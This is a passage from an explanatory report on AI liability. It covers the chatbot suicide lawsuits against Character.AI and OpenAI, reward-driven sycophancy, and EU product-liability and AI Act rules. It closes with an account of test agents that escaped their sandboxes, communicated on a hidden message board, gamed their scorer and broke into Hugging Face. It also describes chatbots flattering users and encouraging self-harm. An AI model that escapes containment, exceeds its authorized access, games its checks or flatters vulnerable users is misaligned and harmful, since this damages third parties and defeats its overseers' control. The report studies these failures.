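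Workers can sometimes influence the specification by bargaining with their employer. EPI's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends making collective bargaining easier so that workers can shape how employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI that threatened their expertise and went on strike in 2023. Few other workers could do the same. Ramamurti notes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that only 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to unions, and that membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI.

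## Chatbots, suicide and the design-defect lawsuits

Product liability law applies more naturally to deaths than to job losses, and it does little for support agents replaced by an automated system. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot developers over relatives' suicides, arguing that the developers should have designed their products differently. Two of the best-known cases concern teenagers, and both families also sued for negligence and failure to warn.

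### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Setzer became deeply attached to one of them, withdrew from his family and from sport, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

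Her original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), begins by alleging that AI developers deliberately give their systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality. According to Garcia, Characters wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that normally mean someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia (2025) later told the US Senate that chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

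Garcia argued that the company could have made the app safer by checking users' ages, letting them report problems, blocking indecent content, and making the Characters less human. The defendants replied that the First Amendment protects the Characters' words as speech, and that product liability does not apply to the app because it is a service. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's answer that a missing age check or filter is not speech.

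Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) proceed. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but thought it had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. The company had compared its app to video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas, but had not explained how the two were alike. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

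Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and they have rejected product-liability claims over violence that video games allegedly inspired. Conway therefore held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas expressed in it. This distinction between design and content is hard to apply because the harm came through conversations. Conway answered that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible, but a plaintiff could say much the same about almost any harmful content in an app. Her distinction works better for a missing age check than for a Character's manner of speaking, which is part of both the design and the expression.

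Conway also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Google could be liable as a component supplier because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had supplied essential computing power. A company that builds a model may therefore face claims over an app that another company sells.

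At this stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The free-speech group FIRE criticized her First Amendment analysis as cursory, since courts had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so she never had to revisit that analysis at trial, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed "in principle" to settle other families' lawsuits.

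### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and over several months it became his closest confidant. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and gave him information he used to end his life, and that it was "functioning exactly as designed". The model he used, GPT-4o, stored personal details, replied in an empathetic tone, tended to agree with users and prompted them to keep talking. His parents say this made him dependent on it.

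Much of the Raines' case concerns OpenAI's written instructions for its models. In 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI published new instructions, called the Model Spec, which told ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, though the instructions still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable it. The Raines consider these rules contradictory, because ChatGPT had to continue conversations that it might be making worse.

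They propose an alternative in which ChatGPT refuses such requests and ends the conversation. They argue that this was feasible because OpenAI already made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted material. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

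This is good evidence that OpenAI could have intervened, but it doesn't show that a flat refusal would be safer. The 2022 rule, as the Raines quote it, covered harmful content, not every mention of suicide. Someone in distress might also take a refusal as a rejection. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or, in the United States, the 988 crisis line. A jury comparing designs would have to consider everyone who raises the subject, including people a sympathetic reply might help.

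The Raines also criticize OpenAI's testing. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on longer conversations. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the post also listed planned improvements, such as easier access to emergency services. OpenAI later added parental controls, which the Raines call superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on.

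### Misuse, causation and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, attributing the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the product for self-harm. OpenAI also said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

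The misuse defense is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, because manufacturers have to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide, so it clearly expected such conversations. It has a better argument when it had less reason to expect the harm. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

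Causation is harder to settle. The Raines must show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. They have a record of ChatGPT's messages to him, whereas the applicants suing Workday can't see how its software treated them. But even a complete record can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations.

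In early 2026 OpenAI supported a request to handle the California cases together, while the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order covered 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until one judge was assigned to them all. In March the state's Judicial Council agreed to coordinate an initial batch of 10, according to *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026). Neither decision addressed whether ChatGPT was defective. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, announced three new cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

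Conway's ruling does not bind California's courts. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that those courts have yet to settle whether social media features count as products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict helps the families suing OpenAI, because a negligence claim can succeed even if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a wider trend of courts looking at how the disputed feature functions and rejecting the argument that software can never be a product.

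### The attorneys general

States have also sued OpenAI to protect consumers. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its complaint in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, as well as under common law. Eight more attorneys general sued on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. (California's suit in November concerns AI agents that broke into another company's computers.)

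To win a deception claim, the state must prove that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, but not that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design existed. OpenAI might therefore satisfy a ruling on deception by changing what it tells the public, without changing the model. A ruling that the design itself was an unfair practice could require changes to the model.

### How training for approval produces flattery

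The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o flattering. But training can also make a chatbot flattering without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, the method used for the box-moving robot. If users' approval counts toward the reward, and users approve of answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with them.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

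Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, while 60% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.62. If the weight on approval rises to 0.6 and the weight on the main signal falls to 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.74. Training now favors the flattering answer, even though neither answer's score on the main signal has changed.

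The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. The update came out two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't have contributed to his death. But the episode would help a plaintiff show that the risk was foreseeable in later models and that a developer can test for it.

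*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments did not measure the risk of suicide, but they suggest that customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's flattery is harmful, and that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it.

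### When a model runs exactly as trained

Flattery of this kind is hard to classify under product liability law. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. Every copy of GPT-4o ran the model that OpenAI had trained, so in that sense none departed from its design. But OpenAI's written rules prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm. If those rules are the intended design, every harmful answer that breaks them departs from it.

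Most plaintiffs avoid this problem by alleging a design defect, as Garcia and the Raines did. They then argue about the developer's choices, including the reward, the instructions, the memory feature and the lack of age checks. In many states they have to present a safer alternative design. California is more favorable to plaintiffs, who can either rely on the consumer-expectations test or show that the design caused the injury. If they show causation, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

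Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would instead classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove that the developer was careless or show what it should have built instead. This makes sense if, for example, a supplier delivers corrupted data that the developer meant to exclude. It fits the GPT-4o update less well, because the thumbs-up ratings accurately recorded what users liked. The mistake was to treat them as a measure of answer quality. Optum made a similar mistake when it used accurate cost data to measure patients' need for care. A court that called such data inadequate would be criticizing the developer's choice of objective, which is a question of design.

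Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who works on the American Law Institute's AI liability project, gives another answer in a 2026 essay for The ALI Adviser. He objects to treating safety goals as the intended design. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate under specified conditions, so one that does so has not malfunctioned even if a passenger is hurt. An AI developer is more likely to set a goal such as "filter harmful content". If that goal counted as the intended design, every harm that got past the filter would depart from it, and the developer would be strictly liable for each failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

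Suppose a filter costs $2 million and reduces expected harm from $10 million to $1 million. If every failure of the filter counts as a manufacturing defect, a developer that installs it can expect to pay $3 million, including $1 million in damages. A developer that never planned a filter has not departed from its own design, so it would pay nothing if it also escaped a design-defect claim. But a plaintiff could cite the filter as a safer alternative, and that developer might then owe $10 million. The perfection tax therefore discourages safety measures mainly where design-defect claims are hard to win.

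Geistfeld would return to what he regards as the original meaning of the institute's 1965 rule, under which a product malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not prove a defect. In the example, the developer would pay $2 million for the filter and users might bear the remaining $1 million.

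| Approach | What the plaintiff must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Usually, that a safer feasible design existed | Requires technical evidence, much of which the developer holds |
| Faulty training data as a manufacturing defect | That the data were inadequate and caused the harm | The data may be accurate but used for the wrong objective |
| Malfunction based on consumer expectations | That the product was more dangerous than consumers expected | A warning may lower expectations without making the product safer |

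Geistfeld's approach is weakest for children and people in crisis, who may not read a warning or be able to act on it. The Raines' design claim fits their allegations better because they object to specific decisions that OpenAI could have made differently.

### User error and personal choice

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that products liability is suited to AI because courts can examine the product without untangling the developer's internal practices. Lawsuits also reveal information about risks that regulators can use to write better rules. Sharkey wants liability combined with safety reviews before release, like those for medicines.

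Sharkey thinks courts should decide whether AI is a product by asking whether the reasons for product liability apply, not whether it is tangible. Millions of people receive the same ChatGPT, so a fault in it can do widespread harm. An AI agent that a developer has tailored to one law firm is more like a service. Ideally, she would put liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, as Calabresi and Melamed advised for accidents. For chatbots, this will often be the developer, because it can change the model for everyone, while each family would have to discover the danger for itself.

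The designer Don Norman argued in *The Design of Everyday Things* that what people call human error is usually bad design. If many people push a door that they should pull, the door needs a better handle. On this view, a developer that knows that lonely users will treat its chatbot as a friend or therapist should design for that use, even if its terms of service discourage it.

The main objection is that design should respect users' choices as well as guard against their mistakes. An adult may want a warm, agreeable companion and understand that it is a machine, and protections for vulnerable users can make the product worse for everyone else. Altman argued in October 2025 that restrictions meant to protect users' mental health had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and he promised to "treat adult users like adults".

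This objection is weak when the user is 14, and it supports checking ages so that adults can have more freedom. It is stronger in the coordinated cases that involve adults, but respecting a person's choice of companion does not require the companion to endorse a delusion or help with self-harm. A developer could let adults choose a chatbot's personality while keeping safeguards that operate only when a conversation becomes dangerous.

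### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, and it would create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue, and developers could not use unreasonable contract terms to avoid liability.

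The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would remove the service defense, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable design and whether the First Amendment limits claims about what a chatbot says.

### What a duty to redesign adds

A developer that only had to pay claims could leave a dangerous chatbot unchanged, set money aside and settle with each family. The developer would have no financial reason to fix the chatbot if the fix cost more than the expected settlements.

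A design-defect rule requires the developer to look for safer designs before release and adopt those whose benefits justify their costs. For a chatbot like GPT-4o, the developer would need to test long conversations as well as single questions, check whether a new reward makes the model flatter users more, and decide what happens when its software detects a user at risk. It would also need to test features that encourage attachment separately for minors. Sharkey adds that a manufacturer's duties continue after the sale, so the developer would have to watch for new dangers and warn users about them.

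A court that finds a design defect usually awards damages and does not order a redesign, so a rich company could pay and leave its product unchanged. The Raines are therefore also asking for an order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users, and for punitive damages, which can exceed the harm. Under the risk-utility test, a family might also receive nothing if the developer had adopted every reasonable safeguard and the user still died. A rule that made developers pay for every death their chatbots caused would compensate that family.

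## The European Union's rules on defective AI products

Courts in California have not decided whether a chatbot is a product. New European Union (EU) liability rules will largely settle that question there on December 9, 2026, by treating all software, including AI, as a product. A separate law, the AI Act, requires developers of high-risk systems to take precautions before they sell them. The EU therefore uses both approaches, with one law to compensate people injured by AI and another to prevent the injuries. But compensation also depends on design, because a developer must pay only if its system was defective.

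### What changes on December 9

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. Software will count as a product whether customers install it or use it online, and commercial software will count even if it is free. AI developers will have the same liability as other manufacturers, as will companies that put their own brand on another developer's system, or that substantially modify a system and then sell it. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity will be exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product will be liable for its defects.

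Information is not a product under the directive, so the contents of an e-book are not covered. A chatbot developer might argue that a harmful answer is only information. The victim could reply that the software caused the harm by generating the answer, since, according to the directive, software can cause damage when it runs. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in Florida when she tried to separate Character.AI's design from the ideas its Characters expressed.

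A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse by users such as children, the product's cybersecurity, and any ability it has to learn after it is sold. A developer that designs a system capable of unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm. A developer also cannot avoid liability just by listing every danger in a warning.

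Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but AI developers often can't because they remain responsible for software they can still update. A developer may be liable if an update makes a safe system dangerous, or if it fails to supply a security fix. It is not liable for the lack of a fix that it supplied but the owner didn't install.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 8. However, it treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a major update could bring a model released in November under the new rules.

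Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

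### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they did not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they did not use for work. Compensation covers resulting losses such as medical bills and lost income. Whether it also covers pain and suffering depends on national law. Neither contracts nor national laws may cap what a victim can recover.

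The directive does not cover pure economic loss, a loss of money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. If the money-making model from the first example emptied European bank accounts, the account holders would probably have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

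### Why "strict" liability still depends on design

A victim has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. In the earlier numerical example, a fix cut the chance of harm from 10% to 2%, and a court would probably find the system defective without it. If the court considered the fixed system safe enough, the developer would owe nothing for any remaining accidents. The developer would then release even the system that earned only 250, as it would under negligence.

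If the court instead decided that the public could expect a risk below 2%, the developer would have to pay for those accidents too, and it would keep the system off the market. The directive's effect on developers therefore depends on how much safety judges demand. Its list of relevant circumstances omits the cost of a safer design and the product's usefulness, both of which American courts weigh under the risk-utility test. European courts could still consider them, because the list isn't exhaustive.

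The directive does differ from negligence when a careful developer misses a flaw.

| Why the system caused harm | Negligence | The directive | Pure strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer carelessly skipped a standard test and missed a defect | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The developer was careful but missed a defect that the best available knowledge could have revealed | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
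| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Does not pay | Does not pay, unless national law removes this defense | Pays |
| The system was as safe as the public could expect | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

The third row describes the development-risk defense. The developer must prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, so its own ignorance is not enough. Knowledge that becomes available after release can also count while the developer still controls the system. If researchers publish a test that would expose a flaw in a model the developer still updates, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have found it. The law firm Covington (2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries that have kept the defense or plan to. Finland does not allow it.

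Pure strict liability would spare courts the difficult question of what counts as a defect but could discourage useful products. Suppose an AI system finds 95 of every 100 tumors in patients whom no doctor would otherwise have examined. If the developer had to pay the five patients whose tumors it missed, it might withdraw the system, even though those five would have been no better off without it and the other 95 benefited. The defect requirement avoids this problem but leaves some injured people without compensation.

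### Evidence and presumptions

To prove a defect, the victim may need test results that only the developer has. Once the victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant material. It may also require the developer to organize existing data into a new document that a nonspecialist can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets and legally privileged advice. But the law firm Reed Smith notes that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. Developers there might therefore find it harder to withhold test results, as Workday did in California, on the ground that their lawyers had directed the tests.

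Courts must presume that a system was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the system obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a system is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, courts must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes a case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. This is a considerably lighter burden than the high degree of probability that many European courts normally require. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

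### The AI Act's duties before sale

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter duties for uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk systems.

Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life. They have to identify known and foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where possible, and test the result. The data-governance rules require them to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to check it for harmful biases. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, not trusting it automatically, and overriding or stopping it. A developer can breach these design duties even if the system injures no one.

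Most of these duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The second group probably includes AI in medical devices. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change.

The delay also affects lawsuits. In the EU, a court can presume that a product is defective if its developer broke a safety rule and the victim suffered the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. An unrepresentative training set that breaks the AI Act's data rules could lead to this presumption, as could the absence of legally required operating logs. Until the high-risk duties apply, victims can't use a breach of them in this way and must rely on other safety rules or prove the defect directly. Colorado's 2024 act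 would instead have helped developers, by presuming that those who followed its rules had taken reasonable care. In the EU, following every rule doesn't protect a developer unless the rules themselves caused the defect.

### A missed tumor

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to find lung tumors, using scans almost entirely from one make of scanner. The system finds 95% of the tumors on those scans but only 70% on scans from another make. In 2029 a German hospital that uses the second make buys the system. The system misses a patient's tumor, and the radiologist, who trusts the system, misses it too. A year later the cancer has spread.

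Under the AI Act, the developer should have considered before the sale whether accuracy would vary between scanners. It should have tested the system on the equipment its customers used, then added more scans or restricted the system to the first make. It should also have told hospitals about the system's limits and designed the system so that radiologists would keep checking the scans. An outside body would normally assess this kind of diagnostic system before it went on sale. If the developer broke these rules, regulators could fine it and make it correct or withdraw the system, but the patient would receive none of the fine.

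She would seek compensation under the German law that implements the directive. She could present her scan and another radiologist's opinion that the tumor was visible, then ask the court to order disclosure of the system's results for each make of scanner. If the results showed that the developer had not used representative data, the court would presume that the system was defective.

She would also have to show that the defect caused her injury. If the system had worked as well on the second make of scanner as on the first, it would have missed 5 tumors in 100 instead of 30. The defect therefore accounts for about 25 of the 30 missed tumors, or 83%. A court that normally requires near-certainty might not accept this as proof. But late diagnosis is the typical result of a system that overlooks tumors, so the court should presume that the defect caused the injury. The developer could rebut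 the presumption by showing, for example, that the cancer was already incurable when she was first scanned.

The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. She could also sue the hospital, but that claim would depend on ordinary national law. If the system had found 95% of tumors on every make of scanner but missed hers, she might receive nothing from the developer, because the system might not be defective.

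### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue for negligence and other fault. It would have covered losses outside the product directive if national law already compensated them, and applied to deployers as well as developers. Victims of high-risk systems could have asked courts to order disclosure of evidence. If a company had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the harm, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to show that the output or failure caused the damage.

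Suppose an employer ignored a legal duty to supervise its hiring software, and the software unfairly rejected an applicant. The applicant might not be able to show that better supervision would have changed the result. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that it would have, leaving the employer to prove otherwise.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On October 22, 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the withdrawal in the European Parliament. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home,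 for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The centre-right Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

The new product directive will already cover an AI system that injures someone at home, so the phone charger example is a poor argument for reviving the old proposal. The old proposal would have been more useful for financial losses and discrimination, but it would still have required fault. Making AI companies pay for those losses even when they are not at fault would require a new law.

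Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the centre-right's Axel Voss had joined Van Sparrentak and others in pointing to gaps. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the AI Act is enough to deal with risks from autonomous agents. But the Act's fines do not compensate victims, so enforcing it better would not fill a gap in liability.

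### Whether liability could replace regulation

Other critics think the AI Act itself goes too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem. This objection gives some support to relying on liability instead. Regulators must guess in advance which uses of AI are dangerous, and their rules impose costs on safe developers as well as careless ones. Under liability, a developer pays only if its system causes harm, and it can choose whichever precaution works best.

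Liability deters a developer only if victims sue, and a patient with a missed tumor may never learn that software read the scan. Suppose a defect will injure 100 patients, who lose €100,000 each, and fixing it costs €3 million. The fix would prevent €10 million of harm, so the developer should make it. But if only 20 of the patients discover that the AI system contributed to their injuries, the developer expects to pay €2 million and saves money by not fixing the defect. The AI Act would require the developer to look for the defect before any patient was hurt.

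Regulation works less well for dangers that nobody thought to write rules about, but liability gives developers a reason to keep looking for them. The records that the AI Act requires would also help a victim prove a defect. The case for simplifying the Act is therefore stronger where its paperwork neither makes systems safer nor gives victims useful evidence.

### Discrimination, lost jobs and unreleased models

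The European Parliament and Council state that discrimination should not by itself trigger liability under the directive. A job applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on equality law, though the AI Act will require developers of hiring tools to check their data for bias. Bias in health care may be different because it can cause physical injury. If a score like Optum's kept a sick patient out of a care program and the patient's health worsened as a result, the patient might have a claim, but would have to show that the score was defective and that the program would probably have helped.

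A support agent who lost a job to an automated system would have no claim under the directive, because the lost wages are pure economic loss. The AI Act would not prevent the dismissal either, because its employment rules cover AI that employers use to recruit, assess or manage workers, not every system that replaces a worker.

The rules apply less clearly to harm caused by an unreleased model. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a developer that used an unreleased model in its business in Paris might be liable. If the model escaped from a test in California and damaged a European's computer, the developer would have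 a good defense. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development as well.

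## The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. California sued OpenAI in November. The state mainly wants a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and it isn't seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf.

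### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specific software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with the internet or with one another. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards found in the models its customers use, because it wanted to measure the most the tested models could do.

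The agents began leaving one another messages in a service that supplied them with software, and exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

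Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the weakness they had to use. They soon worked out the flags another way, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions. The attack didn't help the agents, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

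The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this post as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

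Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report. Their agreement also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved, but they don't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

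### Training, containment and monitoring

Part of the fault lay in how the agents were trained. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the systems around a task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

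Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing a task and 0 otherwise. If the task is impossible, stopping earns 0, while a cheat with a 5% chance of fooling the scorer earns 0.05 on average. Training therefore favors the cheat, whatever damage it does to others. If the developer gives 0.3 for correctly reporting a broken task, stopping to report it becomes the better choice. The agent still has a reason to attempt solvable tasks, because a false report earns nothing. OpenAI has since begun expanding this kind of reward for correct reports. Like the reward that left out the vase, the original score counted only success.

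The test environment was also flawed. The agents exploited vulnerabilities that even the maker of the software service did not know about, which gives OpenAI some excuse. But agents had already taken control of the same service in June. OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities they had used, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI also failed to monitor the test adequately. It already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Safeguards that restrain a model could have hidden what the model was able to do, so OpenAI had a reason to omit them. Omitting a monitor that only reads the reasoning is harder to defend, because it would not have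 affected the measurement.

Employees received several warnings as well. The table draws on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
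| July 4–5 | The software service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, blocked known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
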